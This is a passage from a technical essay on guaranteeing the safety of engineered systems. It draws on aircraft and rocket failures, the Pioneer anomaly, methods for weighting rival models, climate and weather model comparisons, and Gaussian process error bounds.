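The wing was so flexible that its tips rose several metres above its centre in flight. Analyses before the accident accurately predicted this shape in smooth air. They also predicted that the aircraft would pitch up and down in growing oscillations if the tips rose more than about nine metres. The team accepted that instability because no earlier flight or calculation had shown the wing staying bent that far.

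Flight tests gave the team little reason to doubt this. They consisted of a ten-second hop 60 centimetres above the runway and a 15-hour flight on 7 June, in some of the calmest air the programme had encountered at that site. The tips rose by about three to five metres on average during the June flight. On 26 June, turbulence pushed them up to about nine metres twice, and the wing recovered. The third time they reached 12 metres and stayed up. Noll and colleagues explain how the bend sustained itself:

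1. A gust lifted the tips.
2. As the wing bent, its tips twisted so that their front edges pointed upwards, which gave them more lift.
3. The control system responded by raising the flaps along the rear of the wing. The flaps on the outer 12 metres of each side were fixed, so the wing lost more lift in the middle than at the tips.
4. The outward shift of lift held the tips up after the gust had passed.

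The pitching then roughly doubled with each cycle, until the aircraft dived at about two and a half times its maximum design speed and the wing's skin tore off.

Before the flight, a linear analysis had estimated that the new configuration was only about 15 per cent more sensitive to gusts than the old one, measured by bending at the centre of the wing. This estimate agreed fairly well with a fuller simulation for large gusts. But a linear analysis assumes that the response is proportional to the disturbance, so it missed the disproportionate response to small gusts. The hazard report rated the chance of losing stability and control as "remote", and the inquiry found no evidence for that rating beyond engineering judgement.

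The inquiry judged the mathematical models of the aircraft to be adequate and blamed the methods used to solve them. When AeroVironment improved its tools for computing the motion over time, the same models predicted a persistent bend. So the world model contained the physics, and the error came from the analysis. A sound verifier has to bound the error of every approximation it makes, so it would have either found the persistent bend or failed to certify the aircraft.

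The accident destroyed Helios. The inquiry recommended analysing structure, aerodynamics and control together, and showing the crew the wing's bend in real time. The modelling was hard even with hindsight. One NASA team that studied the accident combined a structural model with an aerodynamic one and got a gull-wing shape that Helios had never taken in flight.

### Two Falcon 1 launches

SpaceX's Falcon 1 rocket failed on its second and third flights partly because of how its engine behaved during the same few seconds of each flight. On the second flight, in March 2007, the rocket reached space, but its speed reached only 5.1 of the 7.5 kilometres per second needed for orbit. Elon Musk, the company's founder, explained the shortfall in a statement that Spaceflight Now published eight days later.

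As the first-stage engine shut down, it set the rocket rotating at 2.5 degrees per second, when SpaceX had expected 0.5 at most. The departing first stage therefore struck the nozzle of the second-stage engine, and the second stage had to turn hard to get back on course. This set the liquid oxygen in its tank sloshing at a frequency that interacted with the engine's steering, so the oscillation grew. Eventually the stage began to roll, which flung propellant away from the engine's intake (Spaceflight Now, *SpaceX lays out its to-do list before next Falcon 1 launch*). The engine stopped about a minute and a half early. The review SpaceX released (2007) lists eight anomalies on this flight and identifies the loss of control of the upper stage as the only one known to have kept the rocket from orbit.

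SpaceX had included slosh in its simulations and concluded that the control system would damp it out, but it had not simulated a collision followed by a hard turn. The notes to a podcast episode, *Facing Failure*, say the team had left slosh off its list of top ten concerns, which is weak evidence but fits Musk's account. A proof that covered every rotation rate up to 0.5 degrees per second would have been valid but would not have applied to this flight, because the actual rate was five times higher. SpaceX planned to fit baffles in the tank, adjust the steering and begin the shutdown at lower thrust.

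By its third flight, in August 2008, SpaceX's rocket had a new first-stage engine, cooled by fuel running through channels in its walls. Musk explained that after shutdown, fuel left in the channels met leftover oxygen and kept producing a small thrust (SatNews, 2008). SpaceX had allowed for some thrust after shutdown, but not for how long it lasted. The first stage caught up with the second and hit it.

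The physics here is elementary. If springs or pistons push two stages apart at speed v, and leftover thrust accelerates the lower one towards the upper at a rate a, the gap after t seconds is

vt − ½at²

The gap between the stages closes after 2v/a seconds if the thrust lasts that long. For example, at a separation speed v of 1 metre per second and an acceleration a of 0.5 metres per second squared, the stages meet again after four seconds. SpaceX had this equation but was wrong about how long the thrust would last. The engine pressure during the leftover thrust was only about 10 pounds per square inch. It barely registered on the test stand in Texas, where the surrounding air was at 14.5 pounds per square inch, but in a vacuum it was enough to drive the stage forward. Musk wrote that a very small increase in the delay before separation would have saved the mission. With a longer delay, the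 next Falcon 1 reached orbit in September 2008.

### Finding the error on the ground

NASA found the error in its model of the Space Launch System before the rocket flew, by testing the assembled core stage. The stage steers by swivelling its four engines with eight actuators. When engineers fired the engines with the stage held down on a test stand, the steering did not meet its specifications. Wall, Russell and colleagues report that its response differed from both the model and earlier laboratory data. They traced the difference to the structure around the engines and to friction in the joints on which the engines swivel. This friction is similar to the sticking in the pendulum's pivot, and the engineers had not anticipated its effect on the complete stage from the laboratory data.

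Ground tests can still miss what happens in flight, as they did before SpaceX lost the upper stage of a Starship rocket in January 2025. The most probable cause, according to Space Insider's *SpaceX Engineers Offer Lessons Learned as Team Gears up For Next Starship*, was a vibration much stronger than any seen in ground testing. It strained the fuel system until propellant leaked faster than the vents could clear it, and the propellant ignited. SpaceX planned changes to the fuel lines, the propellant and the engines' thrust. Scientific American's *Can SpaceX Solve Its ‘Exploding Starships’ Problem?* reports essentially the same types of mishap on three flights in a row, although SpaceX describes them differently. Because this case compares flight measurements with ground measurements, it is better evidence about the limits of ground tests than about faulty equations.

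### The Pioneer spacecraft's unexplained acceleration

Rigid equations can also reveal that something is missing. NASA launched Pioneer 10 and 11 in the early 1970s and tracked them towards the edge of the solar system by the Doppler shift of their radio signals, which gives their speed along the line of sight. The signals drifted steadily away from the frequency that the orbital model predicted. Anderson, Lau and colleagues, in *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly*, interpret the drift as an extra acceleration towards the Sun of

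(8.74 ± 1.33) × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared

At 40 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, this acceleration is about 4,200 times weaker than the Sun's gravity. It displaces a spacecraft by about 435 kilometres over one year.

Adjusting the orbital model's parameters could not account for this error. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, whereas the extra acceleration seemed constant. Raising the Sun's mass to fit the drift would also have made the model wrong about the planets, because the same mass governs their orbits. A flexible model trained on the Doppler record alone might have learned the drift as one more regularity and predicted the next month's signal very well, so nobody would have had a reason to look for a cause.

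Heat was an obvious possible cause of the Pioneer anomaly. Radiation carries momentum, so a spacecraft that emits more heat in one direction than in the other recoils slightly. For a craft of about 250 kilograms, an imbalance of about 65 watts would be enough to explain the anomaly, and each Pioneer's plutonium generators gave off about 2,500 watts at launch. Anderson and colleagues nevertheless found that the data did not support the thermal models proposed so far. One difficulty was the short record. As *A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly* explains, heat from plutonium halves every 87.74 years, and a thermal force should fade with it. The force would fall by less than 9 per cent over the 11.5 years of data first analysed, which is easy to mistake for a constant force, but by 21 per cent over 30 years.

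Turyshev, Toth and colleagues largely settled the matter in *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly* (2012). They calculated the thermal recoil from a detailed model of the spacecraft, built from design documents and temperatures recorded in flight. They also wrote the recoil as a formula with unknown coefficients and used the Doppler data to estimate these independently. The coefficients from the two methods agreed within their uncertainties, leaving no anomalous acceleration to explain. *On the possible onset of the Pioneer anomaly* (2015) puts the thermal share at only about 12 per cent, but it gets this figure by averaging two earlier estimates. The agreement between two independent methods is much stronger evidence.

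So the equations helped detect a fault, but slowly, and did not identify it. A convincing explanation came about four decades after launch. Detection also depended on unusually favourable conditions, since few forces act on a spacecraft far from the Sun and radio tracking is extremely precise. The noise in the pendulum's acceleration measurements, at 1 radian per second squared, would hide a comparable effect.

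### Outside the tested range

The four failures with the best-documented causes compare as follows.

| Case | Earlier evidence | Conditions at failure | What interacted | Status of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Bridge | Bridges with crowds below the critical number | Up to 2,000 people | Walkers and deck | Absent from the design |
| Helios | Smooth air, tips up 3 to 5 metres | Turbulence, tips up 12 metres | Wing, fuel-cell masses and control system | In the equations, lost in the linear analysis |
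| Falcon 1, second flight | Simulations with rotation of at most 0.5 degrees per second | 2.5 degrees per second | Engine shutdown, stage separation, slosh and steering | Known, judged controllable |
| Falcon 1, third flight | Engine firings in air | Vacuum | Leftover thrust and stage separation | Known, duration underestimated |

In every case, the system failed under conditions outside the range of the earlier evidence, as did the pendulum certified on slow swings. Every failure also involved an interaction between parts. Engineers usually model a tank, an engine and a steering system separately, and each model can be accurate for the inputs its makers expect. Connecting the parts can produce inputs that none of the separate tests included, such as the hard turn that made the oxygen slosh.

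A design change after testing contributed to two of the failures, Helios and the third Falcon 1. Mechanistic equations should be easy to update for such changes, since an engineer can enter the new masses and recalculate. For Helios, this produced a correct warning about wingtips above nine metres. But a design change can also invalidate an approximation that was good enough before. The linear treatment of gusts had caused no accident on the lighter aircraft, and nothing in the new calculation showed that it was no longer adequate.

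These cases can't show how often mechanistic models fail. Inquiries usually follow failures, so the record contains far more failures than successes. Most of the details about Falcon 1 also come from SpaceX itself. A company or inquiry explaining a failure afterward may make the decisive effect look more obvious than it was beforehand.

These failures also do not show that generic learned models would have been safer. A neural network trained on the June flight of Helios would have had data only from calm air, with the wingtips bent upward by far less than 12 metres, so it would have had no basis for predicting the instability that the physical model did predict. A Gaussian process might have reported high uncertainty at larger deflections, which could have stopped the flight. The thrust that caused the third Falcon 1 to fail was almost undetectable on the test stand in Texas, so it would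 have been almost undetectable in a training set too.

Either kind of model would have needed new data. For Helios, an independent adviser suggested collecting them by adding the weight in steps and measuring at each step how much stability the aircraft lost and how well it recovered from extreme bending. The team declined because it lacked the money and time.

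## How can a guarantee cover several rival sets of equations?

An engineer may have several sets of equations that could each describe a system, proposed by different experts or found by searching data. *Model-form uncertainty* is doubt about which set is right. A confidence set covers only parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the constants in one set of equations. *Nonparametric Stochastic Subspaces via the Bootstrap Method for Characterizing Model Error* (2025) warns that treating model-form uncertainty as parameter uncertainty can make predictions biased and overconfident.

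### Three friction laws for one pivot

Suppose a pendulum's pivot slows it by 0.3 + 0.4 × speed, a mixture of dry and viscous friction. The engineer doesn't know this and considers three simpler laws. Braking is constant in the first (dry), proportional to speed in the second (viscous) and proportional to the square of speed in the third (quadratic, as in air resistance). In the tests, a motor swings the pendulum at 0.5 radians per second half the time and at 1 radian per second the other half. The verifier must decide whether a 1-metre pendulum that passes the bottom at 3.7 radians per second, with its motor off, will stop before it reaches 60 degrees. The table gives each law's least-squares fit and the peak angle it predicts, ignoring noise during the swing.

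| Law | Fitted braking (rad/s²) | At 0.5 rad/s | At 1 rad/s | At 3.7 rad/s | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 68° |
| Viscous | 0.76 × speed | 0.38 | 0.76 | 2.8 | 59° |
| Quadratic | 0.776 × speed² | 0.19 | 0.78 | 10.6 | 45° |
| Real pivot | 0.3 + 0.4 × speed | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 63° |

Only the dry law predicts that the swing will pass 60 degrees, so the verdict depends on how much say that law gets.

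*Bayesian model averaging* weights each law in proportion to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that law, averaged over the values its constant might have. The averaged chance of passing 60 degrees then equals the dry law's weight. Suppose the verifier accepts a risk of up to 5 per cent, the laws start with equal probabilities, and each constant is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 2. After one minute of data, with the same noise and sampling rate as before, the quadratic law has practically no weight. The dry and viscous laws fit about equally badly, so which of them gets more weight depends on the noise. The dry law gets more than 95 per cent of the weight in about a third of one-minute records and less than 5 per cent in about half. In that half, the verifier approves a swing that really reaches 63 degrees.

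The weights also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the pivot. Suppose the dry and viscous laws fit a record equally well, so each gets roughly half the weight. If the engineer lets the dry constant range up to 40 instead of 2, the dry law's weight falls below 5 per cent, although its fit hasn't changed. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) point out this sensitivity in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, and also note that listing a model twice doubles its weight. Twenty slightly different versions of the viscous law would therefore reduce the dry law's weight just as much, and a language model asked for candidate equations might well supply them. If the dry law is right, every swing will fail, not just one in 25, even if its weight is only 4 per cent.

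*Stacking* chooses the weights that predict best. For each measurement yᵢ, let pₖ(yᵢ) be the probability that law k gives it after being fitted to all the other measurements. Stacking picks non-negative weights wₖ, adding up to 1, that maximise the average of

log( Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ) )

With plenty of data from the pivot, stacking gives 49 per cent of the weight to the dry law, 51 per cent to the viscous law and none to the quadratic. The dry and viscous laws err in opposite directions at both test speeds, so a mixture predicts better than either. With only one minute of data, the dry law's weight usually lies between about 35 and 60 per cent, and the verifier rejects the swing. These weights measure how much each law helps prediction at the test speeds, not how likely it is to be true. If the braking had been exactly proportional to speed in the tests but had levelled off above 1 radian per second,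 stacking and averaging would both have given the viscous law all the weight.

A *credal set* needs no weights. The verifier approves the swing only if it is safe under every law on the list, so it rejects the swing because of the dry law alone, and extra copies of the viscous law make no difference. Suppose each law comes with its own 95 per cent confidence set and the true law is on the list. The union of these sets then contains the truth at least 95 per cent of the time, however long the list is, because only the true law's set has to contain it.

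This protection makes the verdict more cautious. With the credal set, the verifier can approve passes at up to 3.32 radians per second, although the real pendulum is safe up to 3.55. (The viscous law alone would allow 3.75.) Adding another candidate law can only lower the limit, and a frictionless one would lower it to 3.13. The computation also grows, because each law needs its own confidence set and reachable set. Three friction laws, four motor models and five sensor models make 60 combinations. Biologists rarely explore rival model structures in depth because of the computation involved, according to *Practical indistinguishability in a gene regulatory network inference problem, a case study* (2025). In climate policy, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembles many model structures from interchangeable modules and finds that a policy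 robust to all of them cuts emissions faster.

Yao and colleagues would ideally build one larger model that contains all the candidates, which turns uncertainty about the law into uncertainty about constants. For the pivot, that model is f + b × speed + c × speed², where no constant is negative. Two test speeds can't determine three constants, but of all the combinations that fit, the true one, with c = 0, lets the pendulum swing highest. Apart from sampling error, the verifier could therefore approve passes at up to 3.55 radians per second, the real limit. The larger model works here only because the true law is a sum of terms the engineer had already thought of.

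### When every candidate is wrong

If the true law is on the list and the tests can distinguish it from the others, its weight under Bayesian averaging tends to 1. Otherwise, as Yao and colleagues explain, averaging eventually selects the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In their example, the data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and the eight candidates are centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Averaging selects the candidate at 3, while stacking keeps a combination. For the pivot, the viscous law is closest, with a mean squared error of 0.009 against 0.010 for the dry law. After about an hour and a half of data, averaging would give the viscous law almost all the weight in nearly every record, and the verifier would wrongly approve the swing almost every time. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends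 stacking for models that a language model has proposed, because there is no reason to expect the true one among them.

The credal set also loses its coverage guarantee. The real swing peaks at 63 degrees, between the 59 predicted by the viscous law and the 68 predicted by the dry law, but a different omitted effect could have put the peak outside that range.

Weights only compare the candidates with one another, so the engineer needs a test of fit to find out whether all of them are wrong. After one minute of data, the average braking at each test speed has a standard error of 0.018. The dry law is wrong by 0.1 at both speeds and the viscous law by 0.12 at the lower one, so a test would reject them both, and the quadratic law as well. *Model Falsification for Predicting Dynamical Responses of Uncertain Structural Systems* (2025) applies such tests to structures shaken by earthquakes. The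 tests rejected every candidate from four classes of linear model, but 89.8 per cent of the candidates from a class that allows for hysteresis survived. If the list had contained only the linear classes, Bayesian weighting would have ranked them without showing that they all fit poorly.

### Choosing among wrong linear systems

Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli (2026), in *Finite-Sample LTI System Identification from a Misspecified Finite Model Set*, analyse this situation for linear systems

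xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

where x is the state, u a random input and w normal noise with variance σ². The engineer has a finite list of candidate pairs (A, B), none of them correct. The best candidate is the one whose predictions have the smallest mean squared error over the data, not counting the noise. That error depends on the covariance of the states and inputs, so the best candidate can change with the experiment, as a pseudo-true parameter does.

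Their simulation shows such a change. The top row of the true A is (0.99, 0.2). One candidate has 0.9 in place of 0.99, which adds 0.0081 times the variance of the first state variable to the mean squared prediction error. Another has −0.05 in place of 0.2, which adds 0.0625 times the variance of the second. When every state is an independent draw with equal variances, the candidate with 0.9 is best. In a single continuous run, the factor of 0.99 lets disturbances build up in the first variable. Once its variance is more than 7.7 times the second's, the candidate with −0.05 becomes the best, as happens in the simulation. A new controller can change the covariance in the same way, so the model that best fits the test data may not be the best one under that controller.

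Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli also bound the chance of picking a wrong candidate. Their algorithm gives each candidate a weight of e^(−η × total squared error) and draws one at random. (For one value of the learning rate η, these are the weights of Bayesian averaging.) If mᵢ is the mean squared error of candidate i and m is that of the best one, then after T samples the chance of failure is at most

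Σᵢ e^(−ηT(mᵢ − m)/2)

where the sum covers all the other candidates. The theorem requires η to be small, with a limit proportional to the gap mᵢ − m, so halving the gap takes about four times as much data. The limit also depends on the true system, which the engineer doesn't know.

The lower bound applies to any algorithm that works for every list and every true system. Its chance of failure is at least

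(1/2.4) e^(−T mᵢ/2σ²)

for each wrong candidate i. (The printed theorem has the square of a difference where the proof's earlier steps give a difference of squares, and the two are not equal in general. The formula above follows from those earlier steps.) Together the bounds show that the chance of failure falls exponentially, but they are far apart when two candidates nearly tie. For the fitted dry and viscous laws after one minute, the lower bound is below one in a trillion, yet the noise favours the wrong one about 42 per cent of the time. Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli suspect that the weakness lies in their proof.

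A list of wrong models can still be better than no list when data are scarce. Without a list, least squares has to estimate every entry of A and B. For two state variables, one input and noise of variance 1, its mean squared error is roughly 6/T after T samples, which falls below 0.0081 only when T exceeds about 740. Until then, a candidate with an error of 0.0081 predicts better, provided the algorithm can identify it. That is easy if the other candidates are much worse, as when engineers derive one model for each possible fault in a machine. In the simulations, using the list worked better at first, but least squares overtook it with enough data because more data can't reduce the error of the best candidate. A guarantee based on the list therefore still needs a bound on that error from another source.

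### How real ensembles have performed

Climate science has the largest collection of rival mechanistic models. Research groups run them on the same historical conditions and can compare the simulated trends with what happened. Blackport and Fyfe (2022), in *Climate models fail to capture strengthening wintertime North Atlantic jet*, compared 303 simulations from 44 models with the winter jet stream from 1951 to 2020. The jet strengthened by 0.52 metres per second per decade, about 20 times the models' average and more than in any of the simulations. Only four simulations showed even half the observed trend. If the real climate were one more draw from the same distribution as the simulations, the chance of its trend being the largest would be 1 in 304.

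Most models predicted that the temperature difference between the west and east tropical Pacific would shrink, but it grew. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, found that only one of 495 simulations had a trend as large as the average observational estimate. Of the 27 trends they reviewed, they count 10 successes (including global mean temperature), 7 partial successes, 6 discrepancies and 4 uncertain cases. They note that discrepancies are easier to publish and that checking many trends will turn up some by chance, so these counts aren't a fair estimate of how often climate models fail. A match can also be misleading. For example, in one generation of models, only the simulations that warmed the planet too much reproduced the observed loss of Arctic sea ice.

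The models are far from independent. *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, 2023) traced 167 of them to 12 main families that share code, and found that models in the same family often behave alike. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) had argued that the spread of an earlier ensemble probably understated the real uncertainty because its models shared defects. *Reliability of regional climate model trends* later found that simulated local temperature trends were reliable overall. But after removing the effect of global warming, it found that the observed trends fell outside the models' range in many more regions than they should have.

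*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts from 26 models, some mechanistic and some statistical. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95 per cent intervals. Most teams predicted too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. Only three models assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period, which may explain part of this shared error.

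The hub's combined forecast was among the most reliable, but it still missed badly when case numbers changed fast. *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) found in European data that most of the benefit of combining models came from the first four or so. Mixing mechanistic and statistical models brought no clear further gain.

### What agreement is worth

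Suppose five models each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly calling a system safe. If their errors are independent, they are all wrong in one case in 100,000. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and would all be wrong if it were, the chance that all five are wrong is at least 5 per cent. Adding more models that rely on the same assumption cannot bring it below that. Agreement among models is evidence against mistakes that each could have made separately, such as coding errors, but not against a mistake they share. An engineer who can add one more friction law to the list gains more from one that drops an assumption shared by all the others than from another variant of the viscous law.

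## How do generic learned models compare with mechanistic ones?

Every friction law on an engineer's list assumes something about how braking depends on speed, whereas a generic model learns this relationship from data. If the pivot has dry friction that nobody thought of, a flexible model fitted to the recorded swings will reproduce most of its effect. A flexible model can also keep improving with more data, as long as the new data come from the conditions that matter. The viscous equation stops improving once its coefficient has reached its best-fitting value, even though errors remain. For many systems, nobody has an adequate equation.

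Generic learned models and mechanistic models compare differently on average accuracy, accuracy outside the data they were fitted to, and whether anyone can prove a bound on their error. A model can predict well on average and still fail outside its data, and it can do well at both without anyone being able to prove a bound.

### Weather on an average day

Weather forecasting is the largest test of the two approaches so far. Physics-based models solve equations for atmospheric motion and use simplified formulas for processes too small for their grid. Learned models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather and can produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor.

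*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned models with HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over land in 2020, two of the three predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three predicted wind better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that express uncertainty. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a 25 per cent lower error than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, on a score that rates the whole forecast distribution. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's error by 14 per cent, so more than half of the gap came from regular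 errors that such a correction can remove.

Generic models are therefore more accurate on average than mechanistic ones, at least where data are this plentiful. They still depend on physics, because their training data come from a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most of them also start each forecast from conditions estimated in the same way.

### Heat and wind beyond the record

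Zhang and colleagues focused mainly on weather more extreme than anything in the training data. They took every case in 2020 in which a place broke its own 1979–2017 record for that calendar month, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. On these cases, HRES had smaller errors than all three learned models at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped near the old extreme.

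Two later papers show how much the equations' apparent win depends on the scoring. Training a network to minimise squared error teaches it to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees, the forecast that minimises expected squared error is 35, which would not break a record of 38. HRES instead computes one possible course of the weather, which may reach 40. Scoring only the days on which a record was broken rewards this and ignores the days on which HRES forecast a record that didn't occur.

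In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which shares an author with the original study, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of error for 2022. Their figures for heat records follow.

| Model | Kind | Records missed | Forecast records that never came |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | Physics-based | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | Learned | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | Learned | 73% | 29% |
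| Pangu-Weather | Learned | 82% | 50% |

HRES scores better than the learned models on a measure that ignores false alarms, but worse at longer lead times on one that penalises them heavily. When Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from their tendency to be too high or too low, they found that the models contained roughly the same information about extremes. A warning service that considers missed heatwaves worse than false alarms could therefore get much of HRES's advantage by lowering the threshold at which it acts on a learned forecast.

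Comparing ensembles avoids the problem because both kinds of model then forecast a distribution. Wessel and colleagues found that the learned ensembles did better even on record heat. In 2022, between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than any member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. The statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9 and 16 per cent, but the corrected ensemble forecast records too often.

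The choice of reference data also matters. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 795,818 and 622,799 heat records, but only 317,268 appear in both. The models' ranking against the second reconstruction depends on the score and the time of day. The learned models led again when compared with data from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. About half the records exceeded all their forecasts, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble. This is better evidence about heat than the original comparison, but it covers one variable in one year.

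*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested the model behind WeatherNext 2 on tropical cyclones in 2025. The learned model predicted the storm's track better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms. But it underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference.

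So neither side leads clearly on extreme weather. A local record is also not always an extrapolation in the sense that matters for the pendulum. A temperature never recorded in London can be ordinary in Madrid, and a network trained on global data may have learned from Madrid. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar explanation for one learned model's success with the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024.

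### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Planetary orbits allow a cleaner test because the true law is known. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and wrote each one as a sequence of planetary positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the next bin. The network had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in position.

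They then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newtonian mechanics. They trained it a little further on a small new task and examined how it generalised. If it had organised its knowledge around masses, relative positions and velocities, it should have learned simple functions of those quantities easily. Across 100 such tasks it learned them poorly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

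In a second test, the network's new task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true state.

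The force test is somewhat unfair to the network. A light planet's mass cancels out of its own equation of motion, so its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. Even Jupiter moves the Sun by only about a third of the width of one bin. The comparison model was given the masses, which the network could hardly infer from positions. This can explain errors in how the formulas depend on mass, but not why three of the five omit distance, which was in the data.

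Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the set-up and got a different result. They first blamed the bins, because a network starts with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and Vafa and colleagues' trained network had recovered this geometry only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. Then they varied how many past positions the network could use.

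| Past positions available | Force recovered (R²) | Shape of the ellipse recovered (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The R² values show how well a weighted sum of the network's internal activations reproduces each quantity, with 1 being perfect. With 100 positions, the network in effect fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it has too little to fit an ellipse. For a short time step Δt, Newtonian motion gives

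next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration is the only term the network has to work out for itself. The force appeared, then, because the researchers had built in an assumption about mechanics, namely that the last two positions are enough. Liu and colleagues did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' probe, and all their planets orbited the same sun, so a network that generalises Newton's law across solar systems remains undemonstrated in this work.

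For a safety guarantee, the most important result is that the network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one that represented forces. Choosing a model by its prediction error would therefore have selected the ellipse. If a spacecraft on one of these orbits fires its engine, Newton's equation needs only an extra term for the thrust, while an ellipse fitted to the old orbit is wrong. Mechanistic models extrapolate better when someone changes the system in a way the equations describe. They have no such advantage when the new conditions introduce an effect the equations omit, as the pendulum certified on slow swings showed.

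### A confidence band for the pivot

A guarantee needs a bound on the model's error as well as good predictions. Gaussian processes are the generic models best suited to this, because theorems give a computable bound on their error.

Take the pendulum with dry friction, and suppose the engineer knows the gravity and torque terms and wants to learn only the braking h(v) at each speed v. The engineer first chooses a *kernel*, a function that states how similar the braking should be at two speeds. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

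k(v, v′) = exp(−(v − v′)²/2)

which makes the braking similar at speeds within about 1 radian per second of each other. From the data, the Gaussian process computes an estimate μ(v) and a standard deviation σ(v), which is small near the measured speeds and returns to 1 far from them. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a bound that holds at all speeds at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

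|h(v) − μ(v)| ≤ β σ(v)

β = B + (R/√λ) × √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

R measures the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the fit, and K holds the kernel's value for every pair of measured speeds. (The printed formula counts the logarithm of the determinant twice; the version above agrees with the paper's next line.) B is an upper limit on the *norm* of h, a kernel-dependent measure of how large and uneven the braking curve is. With this kernel, a norm of at most 2 implies that the braking is at most 2 radians per second squared at every speed.

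Suppose the engineer assumes B = 2 and uses 26 minutes of data at speeds up to 0.4 radians per second, with the usual noise. The logarithm of the determinant is then about 27, and β for 95 per cent confidence is 2 + 5.8 = 7.8. The band is narrow where there are data, at ±0.03 near zero speed and ±0.07 at 0.4 radians per second.

At 4 radians per second, σ is back to 1, so the data contribute nothing and only the assumed norm limits the braking, to between −2 and 2. That range includes zero braking, which would let the pendulum swing to 79 degrees. The verifier correctly rejects the swing, since the real pendulum passes 72 degrees. The viscous equation, however, produced a certificate for it, though it was also fitted to slow swings.

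### A constant nobody can look up

Yet the band is wrong even at speeds the engineer measured. Dry friction jumps from −0.3 to 0.3 as the pendulum changes direction, but the estimate is a smooth curve through zero, so just above zero speed the error is about 0.3, ten times what the bound allows.

A careful engineer would notice a problem, because the fitted curve itself has a norm of about 18. Raising B to 20 removes the contradiction but widens the band near zero speed only to ±0.1, still a third of the actual error. No value of B would make the theorem apply. Every function with a finite norm under a continuous kernel is continuous, and dry friction is not. (Sorting the residuals by speed would expose the jump here, as it did for the viscous equation, but not a jump at speeds outside the data.)

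The squared-exponential kernel excludes many smooth functions as well as those with jumps. A function with a finite norm under this kernel must approach zero at large inputs, and its values on any interval determine it everywhere. Straight lines and sine waves don't approach zero, so they have infinite norms, and every term in the exact pendulum equation violates the assumption. Functions of modest norm can closely approximate a line or a sine over a short range, which is why the bound often works in practice. Matérn kernels require less smoothness and admit lines and sines over a bounded range, but the engineer still has to supply a value for B.

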